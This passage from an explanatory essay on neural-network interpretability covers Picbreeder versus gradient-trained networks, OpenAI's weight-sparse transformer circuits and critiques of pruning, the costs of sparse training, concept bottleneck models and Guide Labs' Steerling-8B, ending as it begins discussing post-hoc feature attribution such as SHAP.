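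The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues support treating interpretability as a relation between a model and a person with a particular task. The same linear formula helped people with one question and not with another, and seeing the weights helped the researchers find a flaw but made participants less likely to correct it. The researchers also argue that user behaviour should define what counts as interpretable. That goes slightly too far, because their warning message improved people's decisions without giving them any information about the model, and people can make better decisions by paying closer attention to the apartment.

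The model still limits what any reader can do. Most adults could learn to apply the two-input price formula, but nobody could do the same with a billion weights. Unlike the number of inputs, interpretability depends on the people using the model as well as the model itself, so developers who call a model interpretable need to say who can understand it and what those people can do with it. The size of any trade-off between interpretability and accuracy depends on these details. A bank might give up a point of accuracy for a formula that helps its auditors but only confuses its loan officers.

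## Can a language model be trained so that people can follow its circuits?

A circuit is the small part of a language model that carries out a single behaviour, and people might be able to follow a large model one circuit at a time. Ordinary training does nothing to make circuits easy to follow, so some researchers have changed the training to see whether people can follow the resulting networks.

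### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that compute the same thing but learned it in different ways. Each network draws a single picture by taking in each pixel's position and outputting its colour. Colouring each pixel by the activity of one hidden neuron shows what that neuron does across the whole image.

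The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures generated by neural networks. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site altered the parents' networks to make the next generation, sometimes adding neurons. Visitors had no target and chose whatever looked interesting. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same architecture, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and its picture looks identical to the original.

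The two networks' hidden neurons look very different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it only distorts the picture.

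The two networks have the same architecture and outputs, so the difference between them must come from how they got their weights. The researchers also checked some combinations of neurons and found disorder there, which is some evidence against the objection that the trained network is orderly in combinations of neurons rather than in single ones.

The skull is a favourable example, though. An orderly network had generated it, so the researchers knew before training that one existed. Picbreeder networks also grow from small ones and can use symmetrical activation functions, which suit a skull. Nobody knows whether a similarly orderly network exists for English. Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models have the same kind of disorder, but their evidence is anecdotal. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every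 time with chickens, ducks and geese. They don't claim that gradient descent must always produce disorder, or that breeding is a better way to train networks.

Gradient descent can produce more orderly networks if developers train for order. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the hidden activity of the first, and penalised the first whenever its activity was hard to compress. Regular patterns compress well, so the penalty favours them. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular neurons, and the picture was almost unchanged. In a test on arithmetic problems, the first network needed only about a twelfth as many training steps to solve unseen problems when the penalty was used, not counting the work of training the second network. Making a network more orderly therefore need not make it worse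 at its task, at least on problems much simpler than language.

### Holding most weights at zero

The OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* forces most of a language model's weights to be zero. This discourages superposition, because a neuron with only a few connections is less able to take part in unrelated calculations.

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, divides text into short pieces called tokens and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and the positions in this list are called channels. Every layer reads from the channels and adds to them. Layers of ordinary neurons, which work on one token at a time, alternate with attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

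After every training step, OpenAI's program keeps a set number of weights in each of a layer's tables, choosing those furthest from zero, and sets the rest to zero. If a table contains 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and the program keeps two, it keeps 0.9 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can become non-zero again if a later step makes it large enough. The program starts by keeping all the weights and usually lowers the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The program also limits activity so that about a quarter of the neurons and channels are active at a time.

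The models learned from Python code that other language models had written. The researchers then tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. Four of the choices were:

- a single or a double quotation mark to close a string (a piece of quoted text), to match the opening one
- one closing bracket or two at the end of a list, depending on whether it is inside another list
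- ".add" or "+=" after a variable, depending on whether it holds a set or a string
- "enumerate" or "range" in a loop, depending on whether the loop has two variables or one

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a token's channels. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the text at hand. A program then looks for the switch settings that minimise

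task loss + penalty × number of nodes left on

Gradient descent can't adjust an on/off switch directly, because a sudden jump has no useful slope, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The researchers used this form of pruning to look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, meaning that it typically gives the correct answer a probability of about e^−0.15, or 86%.

The researchers pruned ordinary dense models in the same way. When the sparse and dense models predicted their training text equally well, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. Some of this reduction is automatic, because each neuron in a sparse model has fewer connections to count. Freezing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so those nodes are necessary for it.

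Because a small circuit could still be incomprehensible, the researchers chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day working through each one by hand.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. It relies on one attention layer, where each token has a query, a key and a value. For each token, the layer computes a weighted average of the values of all tokens up to and including that one, giving the most weight to those whose keys best match its query.

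Suppose the code so far is print("hello and the model has to close the string. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either type. A second becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal as the key and the second neuron's signal as the value.
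3. The last token before the closing mark has a constant positive query. It therefore gives most weight to the opening mark and copies that mark's value.
4. A positive result makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative result makes it predict a single one.

In a made-up example, the opening mark gets 95% of the weight, and its value is 2 if it is a double mark and −2 if it is a single one. All other values are zero, so the result is 1.9 for a double mark and −1.9 for a single one.

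This is a complete account of how a working language model performs one task, and a reader can check every step. It doesn't explain everything those neurons do. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine. The researchers also found that some of the circuit's nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

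The model also has to predict whether a list closes with one bracket or two. The researchers found that each opening bracket triggers a detector. An attention layer then averages the detector's signal over all the text so far, and a later attention layer compares the average with a threshold. If the average is above the threshold, the model predicts two brackets.

Because the model averages over tokens instead of counting brackets, it should misjudge long nested lists. Suppose it treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. One opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2, so the model closes both lists correctly. If the nested list runs to 40 tokens, its two opening brackets give an average of only 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with a single bracket.

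The unpruned model made this mistake when the researchers gave it longer lists. They also reasoned that unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list would raise the average, and such a comment made the model close a simple list with two brackets. These tests are better evidence than a low task loss because the researchers used the circuit to predict correctly how the unpruned model would behave on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

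Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Studying the readable model led the researchers to a weakness in the dense models, which they could not read, but this doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit.

The bracket circuit would have been hard to find without knowing what to look for, because its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly clear. It appears to copy the variable's name to the place where the code first assigns it a value, and later use the name to look up the type.

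### Can pruning produce a false circuit?

Pruning keeps whatever nodes give the right answers, even if the full model uses them differently. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main OpenAI experiments on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, but on one of the three tasks only some of them did, and the difference was small.

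Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about ten nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed with the right rule, matching the first person's gender, or with a wrong one, choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it can't have been relying on the wrong rule. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced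 circuits that almost always failed on these same-gender sentences.

Drori blames the pruning method and says we can learn little from these results about the promise of sparse training itself. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. OpenAI's bracket circuit did better, since it predicted the full model's behaviour. Anyone relying on a pruned circuit would need to test it in a similar way.

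In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules that might describe those places, such as "just after a word like 'shouted'". The researchers tested each rule by restoring the weight only in some places.

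Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0002, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. Restoring the weight everywhere else should then lower the loss very little. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the places where it didn't apply accounted for at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of the text. The rule also had to hold reliably on ten new samples of text.

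| Model | Training text | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | General text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training made weights about six times as likely to have a reliable rule, but even in the sparse models, at least 85% of non-zero weights had none. About a quarter of the weights that most affected the model's predictions had a reliable rule. These rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

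### What sparse training costs

Extra zeros make a model of a given size less capable. But OpenAI found that making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits, because there are more possible places for its few connections. Larger models take more computation, however, and overall the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run.

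OpenAI's researchers don't expect models of this kind to ever match the leading ones. They hope to build some as capable as GPT-3, from 2020, but have not yet found a way to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, the study's first author, calls the expense a "terrible cost" but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

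Training a model whose weights are mostly zeros is inefficient partly because today's chips are fast mainly at multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way and only about 60 trillion by other means. Zeros scattered among the weights break up the blocks. A program can multiply the zeros anyway, which wastes almost all the work, or skip them and run on the chip's slower circuits.

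Better software helps a little. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that new programs for graphics chips make sparse models up to 30% faster to run and 24% faster to train. These gains are useful but tiny compared with a hundredfold increase in computation. New chips might help more, but OpenAI's researchers argue that no chip could ever handle scattered weights as efficiently as solid blocks, because the wiring to deliver each weight separately takes up space.

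The training method is also inefficient. For each layer, a training step uses three large matrix multiplications to calculate the layer's output, the gradients for its inputs and the gradients for its weights. Skipping zeros could speed up the first two. The third must still be done in full, because the gradients for the zero weights are used to decide which of them should become nonzero again. If all three take equally long, skipping zeros can make training at most three times as fast. Many neurons also stop responding during training, which wastes capacity. OpenAI's researchers think these problems can be solved, for instance by estimating which weights should become nonzero again instead of calculating this exactly at every step.

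### Cheaper ways to make a model sparse

Developers can also limit how many neurons are active at once, without restricting the weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any token. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to predict which passages would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 61% for those of a dense model that predicted the stories equally well, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

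Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons was enough to keep 95% of that probability. For 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains only one prediction, whereas OpenAI's circuits cover a whole task.

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, used sparse activity in a much larger model, with 1.3 billion weights. Before each layer of neurons, the model rewrites its activity as a few features from a very long list. Storing the whole list would take too much memory, so the model calculates each feature's direction from its number in the list when needed. The sparse model required 6.7 times as much training text as a dense one to reach about the same loss, and the fastest version took about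 1.2 times as long per token, so training takes roughly eight times as long. The researchers' overall estimate is 8 to 14 times.

That is far less than 100 times, but this model is less readable than OpenAI's because its attention layers and the connections between its features remain dense. Its features also scored lower on automated descriptions than features that a separate network extracted from a dense model after training, though they did better on several other tests.

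Another way to save money is to start from a dense model that somebody has already trained. OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with added layers that translate each model's activity into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activity. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark, which suggests that the translated signal represented the same thing in both models.

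Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, directly converted a dense model, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small from 2019, into a sparse one. They replaced each large table of weights with two sparse tables whose product approximates the original, then trained the non-zero values further. The result had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of non-zero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting the text OpenAI originally used to train GPT-2, while training the other model used 2.9 billion. Both models kept about a third as many weights as the dense tables had, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that keep only one in 1,000.

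Other researchers build human concepts into a language model (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*) or look for small circuits in ordinary dense models (Arora, Wu and colleagues, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*).

### Costs that may remain

Even with better chips and training methods, a model with less superposition would need more neurons to do the same work, because fewer features share each neuron. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model had eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model that matched its loss. They are optimistic about this extra width because, in their experiments, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required a layer only about 2.3 times as wide. But all their models were small and trained only on children's stories, so the ratio could be different for a large general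 model.

Even OpenAI's sparse models spread some concepts over several nodes, especially in harder tasks. The researchers suggest that wider models might stop doing this, or that a little superposition might always be an advantage. If it is, a developer who insists on one concept per neuron will always have to accept a larger or less accurate model.

Even if training became more efficient, the circuits would still be hard to read. A researcher can work through nine connections in a day, but OpenAI's researchers expect complex behaviours in more capable models to have extremely large circuits, which people may need other AI systems to interpret. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, the behaviour could be too complicated for anyone to follow even if sparse training made every neuron readable.

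## Can human concepts be built into a network without losing accuracy?

Researchers who train sparse models let each network form its own internal units and then try to work out what the units mean. Developers can instead start with concepts people already use, such as "hooked beak" or "contract law", and train the network to base its answers on them.

### Concept bottlenecks and prototypes

Koh and colleagues introduced the best-known design of this kind in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept bottleneck is a layer that holds values for human-named concepts, and the network makes its prediction from those values alone. The first part of the network takes a photograph of a bird and gives each concept a value, such as 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.1 for "hooked beak". The second part predicts the species from these values. If the second part is a weighted sum, a reader can check how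 much each concept contributed to the prediction. A birdwatcher who can see that the beak is hooked can correct that value and get a new prediction.

On a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, the most accurate concept bottleneck identified about 80% of the birds correctly, compared with 82% to 83% for an ordinary network. The concept bottleneck did slightly better than the ordinary network at grading arthritis from knee X-rays.

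In their April 2026 survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues explain that such models often lose accuracy because the list of concepts may leave out information that the task needs. Doctors already grade knees by a short list of features, such as bone spurs and the space left in the joint. That list may suit its task better than a list of colours and beak shapes suits telling apart 200 kinds of bird.

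Prototype networks don't need a list. *This Looks Like That* (2019), by Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, describes one that stores small patches of training photographs, such as the head of a particular cardinal, and measures how closely some part of a new photograph resembles each patch. It scores each species by a weighted sum of these similarities. On the same birds, its accuracy ranged from about 3 percentage points above to 3.5 points below that of an ordinary network, depending on which network the team built it from. Prototypes have no names, however, so the user can see that the network matched one bird's head to another's but has to guess whether the colour or the shape mattered.

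At the time, then, building concepts or prototypes into an image network cost a few points of accuracy at most, and sometimes nothing.

### When a concept carries more than its name

The 80% figure for birds comes from a version in which Koh and colleagues trained both parts of the network together. Joint training adjusts the concept values both to match the labels and to reduce mistakes about the species. Crows and blackbirds both have black wings, so the correct value for "black wings" is 1 for both. If the network gives crows 0.95 and blackbirds 0.85, both values still mean "yes", but the second part can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's value carries information beyond whether the concept is present.

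Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" whose value also encodes a person's gender. An explanation could be correct about how much the "sports" value affected the output and still mislead the reader about why the output changed.

Koh and colleagues also trained the two parts separately, giving the second part the correct labels instead of the first part's estimates. The second part then could not learn a hidden code, and accuracy on the birds fell to about 76%. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the second part also could not learn to handle the first part's mistakes. Still, the version whose accuracy came closest to an ordinary network's was also more open to leakage.

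Later researchers added a side channel to carry information that the concepts miss. The survey calls these models hybrids and describes them as giving up some fidelity to gain capability. A side channel removes one reason for leakage, since the network no longer has to encode extra information in the named concepts. But the network may then send most of its information through the side channel and make little use of the concepts.

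### A language model with 33,732 labelled concepts

Steerling-8B is a hybrid of this kind with 8 billion weights. Its developer, Guide Labs, sells interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they perform well. The company released the model in February 2026, and the paper by Madsen and colleagues followed in August.

Nobody had a list of concepts broad enough for general text, so Guide Labs made one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. Software grouped tags with similar meanings, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 entries, nearly all of them topics, though about 80 describe tone. A smaller network then labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages, with concepts from the list.

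The researchers showed nine annotators the words most typical of each of 100 concepts and asked whether the words formed a recognisable idea. The annotators said yes in 55% of responses and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5. Guide Labs' names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. Guide Labs' names therefore suit the training passages, at least in this small sample. The study doesn't test whether the trained model uses each concept in the same sense.

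In Steerling, 32 layers turn the text into a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. An ordinary language model calculates the scores for possible next tokens directly from this list. Steerling first splits the list into labelled concepts, "discovered" concepts that the model forms during training, and a residual containing whatever remains. Steerling fills in blanks in blocks of 64 tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right, but the researchers also tested the concept layer on ordinary left-to-right models.

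The labels are imprecise, because they show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token. Training therefore combines the concept's values at the separate tokens into one value for the passage:

passage value = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the concept is labelled as present, training pushes this number towards 1, and a high value at any one token is enough to bring it close. Other terms in the loss train the discovered concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss and to overlap with them as little as possible. Training also drops parts of the residual at random to make the model rely on it less.

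To limit leakage, the developers at first replaced the model's own concept values with the correct labels, then did so only half the time, and stopped in a later stage. An experiment on a smaller model shows why they didn't stop sooner. They asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the words that each concept promotes match its name. The average rose to about 3.7 when they kept replacing values half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased out the replacement during the main training. Both versions did equally well on the tests of ability, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

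### Splitting a score exactly

Steerling's score for a possible token y is

score(y) = Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ is the value, between 0 and 1, of labelled concept i, and Kᵢ is the direction that represents the concept, given as a list of 4,096 numbers. The symbols uⱼ and Uⱼ mean the same for the discovered concepts. The residual is ε, and W_y is the list of output weights for token y. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products.

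Suppose that the lists have only two numbers, and that the hidden state is (2.2, 0.9). The labelled concept "football" has a value of 0.9 and the direction (2, 1), so it supplies (1.8, 0.9). A discovered concept with a value of 0.4 and the direction (0.5, −1) supplies (0.2, −0.4). Together they make (2.0, 0.5), which leaves a residual of (0.2, 0.4). If the output weights are (1.5, 1) for "goal" and (0.5, −1) for "vote", the scores divide as follows:

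| Part of the hidden state | Contribution to "goal" | Contribution to "vote" |
|---|---|---|
| "Football" | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Discovered concept | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Residual | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Total score | 4.2 | 0.2 |

The model converts scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each, so "goal" is about 55 times as likely as "vote". Deleting only the football contribution lowers the score for "goal" to 0.6, which makes it only about 1.5 times as likely as "vote". In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts contribute to any score, so the breakdown has no more than 161 lines.

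The concepts and the residual add up exactly to the original hidden state because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts don't supply. Random directions with made-up names would also give an exact sum if the residual were defined the same way. An exact sum is therefore informative only if the residual is small and the concepts mean what their names suggest.

Madsen and colleagues measure the first condition as the concepts' share of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the example, the share for "goal" is (3.6 + 0.1)/(3.6 + 0.1 + 0.7) = 84%. Steerling's average was 85% after the main training, 88% after a second stage and 89% after training to follow instructions, which leaves 11% to 15% in the residual.

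These figures count discovered concepts as well as labelled ones, so they don't show that people can understand 88% of each prediction. Because there are three times as many discovered concepts as labelled ones, the share that comes from concepts named in advance could be much smaller. Ignoring the signs can also make the residual seem less important than it is. If labelled concepts add 3 to a score, discovered concepts subtract 3 and the residual adds 0.8, the concepts' share is 6/6.8 = 88%, although the final score of 0.8 equals the residual.

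The discovered concepts have no names until somebody studies them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes inferring what each one represents from the words it promotes most. This inference is a post-hoc explanation, even though the concept is part of the model.

On the second condition, the labelled concepts averaged 3.77 out of 5 after the second stage, as rated by a language model. A 4 means that the promoted words mostly fit the name, and a 3 means that a significant number are off topic.

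The residual also seems to be necessary. When the researchers trained a smaller model without one, its score on a test of completing everyday descriptions levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. The two results are compatible, because a model can need the residual while it learns and depend on it less afterwards. The first result fits the older finding on birds that forcing everything through the concepts lowers accuracy.

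### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's weights. In the smallest model tested, which had 9 million weights outside that layer, it accounted for 89%. The share falls as models grow because the list of concepts stays the same length, so doubling the length of the hidden state doubles the size of the concept layer but roughly quadruples that of every other layer. Madsen and colleagues expect the share to drop below 1% in the largest models.

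The researchers hope to reach millions of concepts, but storing a million labelled concepts in the present way would take about 2 × 4,096 × 1,000,000 ≈ 8 billion weights, as many as Steerling has in total. They already compress the discovered concepts. In a smaller model, this compression lowered the concepts' share of the scores from about 90% to about 80%, with no loss of ability.

Labelling the training text takes computation too. The labelling network has about 0.6 billion weights and processed 1.5 trillion tokens. At two operations per weight for each token, that comes to roughly 2% of the computation used to train Steerling.

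The more difficult question is how much the concept layer hurts the model's predictions. To find out, the researchers trained left-to-right models and fill-in-the-blank (diffusion) models, both with and without the layer. At each of four computing budgets they trained four to six sizes of model and gave the smaller ones more text, so that every run used about the same amount of computation. They estimated the lowest loss achievable at each budget and fitted a curve to the four results:

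lowest loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of computation, and b shows how quickly the loss falls as C grows.

| Kind of model | b without concepts | b with concepts | Fall in loss for 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.060 | 0.070 | 13% without, 15% with |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 | 11% without, 15% with |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer causes a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* calls it "a fixed tax". However, the fixed quantity is a difference between exponents, so the ratio between the two losses changes with the budget. Taken literally, the curves mean that models with the concept layer improve faster and would eventually overtake those without it. The researchers don't believe this, pointing out that the concept layer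 takes up most of the smallest models, which makes those models unusually bad and the improvement from there unusually steep.

The experiments therefore give no sign that building in concepts reduces accuracy more as models grow, but they don't show how large the reduction is in a big model. The paper describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the amounts it lists rise only about fiftyfold, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 operations. Steerling used 7.6 × 10^22, about 250 times the largest amount. A second formula, which allows for a minimum loss that no amount of computation can remove, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling. The actual loss was 2.72, which is worse than predicted but fairly close for such a large extrapolation. The estimate of the minimum is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from about 0.1 to 2.5 for diffusion models with concepts.

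Their measures of interpretability also improved with more computation. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately, and models trained on more text had concepts that better matched their names. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text, so no single choice is best for both measures. Steerling was slightly below the values predicted from computation alone for the concepts' share of the scores (0.88 instead of 0.92) and for the match with their names (3.77 instead of 3.87).

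### Steerling beside other models

Guide Labs also compared Steerling with open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average scores on seven tests before instruction training and on six tests, some of them different, afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
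| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | no result |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other six models average 57.8 before instruction training. Steerling scores about 11% below that, which matches the paper's statement that it comes within roughly 10% of its peers. It beats two of them and scores almost 16 points below the best. After instruction training, it is 26% below the average of the other five models. The models it is compared with all came out between 2023 and early 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how the design would perform in a leading model of late 2026.

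The comparison also doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on accuracy. The competitors differ from Steerling in their training text, methods and computation. Madsen and colleagues also made mistakes that had little to do with concepts. They hid too many of the tokens late in training, and the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell to 30%. A second stage of training with less masking and a better mix of text raised it to 46%. The original training text also contained too little mathematics and code. A model trained the same way as Steerling but without the concept layer would give a much better estimate of the concepts' effect.

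The result does rule out the strongest version of the trade-off, that a language model with a layer of named concepts cannot be competent. Steerling handles general text using far more concepts than the bird models had, and it outperforms some ordinary models that took more computation to train.

### Do the concepts explain the decision?

In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a critic warns that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is at least partly wrong, because the concept contributions are terms in the final sum, and deleting one changes the score. But the model calculates the concept values from a hidden state that 32 ordinary layers have already produced. That hidden state may already encode "goal" as the next word, and "football" may be active for that reason. The breakdown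 shows what the hidden state contains, but not how the layers produced it.

The researchers' own steering tests support part of the criticism. They added a concept's direction to the hidden state in the earlier layers, which should make the model write about that concept. A language model then rated each text from 0 to 2 on quality and on how clearly it expressed the concept.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
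|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding its direction, after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Adding its direction, after extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Adding the direction brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the writing was worse. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model's training had not included such changes. After they trained it to respond to them, both scores rose. Earlier layers therefore can't necessarily use a direction that matters in the last step.

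The paper acknowledges this limit. It says that "inherently interpretable" applies to particular questions about an output, and that it does not claim "that the entire model is human-understandable". It also cautions that the model's links to its training text show passages that resemble an output, but don't prove that those passages caused it. The company's announcement went further, telling readers that Steerling could trace its words to the training data that "drove the output".

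### Why it costs so much less than sparse training

OpenAI's weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, while Steerling's concept layer adds about 4% to the weights. The two figures differ so much largely because the extra computation and the extra weights serve different purposes.

| | Steerling-8B | OpenAI's weight-sparse models |
|---|---|---|
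| What people can read | The last step, from hidden state to scores | The connections that carry out a behaviour |
| How much of the output it covers | Every token | A few simple behaviours, each studied by hand |
| What remains hard to read | The 32 layers before the last step | Complex behaviours with large circuits |

When Steerling closes a quotation in Python code, it might report that a concept such as "text strings in programming" raised the score of the double quotation mark. That would tell a user which topic the model associated with the passage, but not how it selected the right mark, which OpenAI's circuit does explain. But Steerling can produce its report immediately for any sentence, while each of OpenAI's circuits took about a day of work.

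The model by Mack and colleagues, which has readable features but dense attention layers, falls between the other two and takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model. The three projects suggest that the penalty for readability grows as people can follow more of the calculation. This is only a rough pattern, because the projects use models of very different sizes and measure the penalty in different ways. Still, it means Steerling's 4% is not a sound estimate of the penalty for a fully readable language model.

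The April 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues offers a way to place these designs. It sorts language models with built-in interpretability by five principles:

| Principle | Main idea | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Every operation has a form that people can read | Additive models | Less flexible and slower to train |
| Concept alignment | Internal values stand for human concepts | Concept bottlenecks | Needs labels or limits what the model can express |
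| Representational decomposability | Different factors occupy separate parts of the hidden state | Backpack models, which store several fixed meanings for each word | Hard to enforce without many labels |
| Explicit modularization | A router sends each input to a few specialised modules | Mixture-of-experts models | Routing complicates training |
| Latent sparsity induction | Training leaves few connections or neurons in use | Weight-sparse models | Harder to train, and may lose ability |

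The survey places OpenAI's models under latent sparsity induction. It doesn't discuss Steerling, which fits best under concept alignment, among the hybrids. Steerling also partly resembles the decomposable models, because a penalty keeps its labelled and discovered concepts apart. The principles can be combined. For example, a developer could put a concept layer on top of a weight-sparse network. Users would then have named concepts at the end and readable connections before them, but sparse training would be just as inefficient.

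Gao and colleagues also warn that researchers mostly judge such models by indirect measures of understanding, such as how sparse the models are or how well they separate their features. Most of the evidence for Steerling is indirect in this way, and language models supplied many of the ratings. Its human study tested whether people recognise the concepts. A more demanding test, like the apartment-price experiments, would show people the concept breakdown for some of the model's answers, then ask them to predict what it will write next and where it will go wrong.

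## How far can an ordinary network be understood after training?

Nearly all the networks in use are dense, and their training didn't require them to use named concepts or to set extra weights to zero. If researchers can work out after training how such a network reaches its answers, its opacity was due to our ignorance, which research can remove. But Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explanations produced after training may be unfaithful to how the network works.

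### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to an output. SHAP, one of the methods that Selbæk and Hammer compared with additive models, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a profit among partners. It switches the inputs one by one from reference values to the applicant's real values, records how much the output changes each time, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

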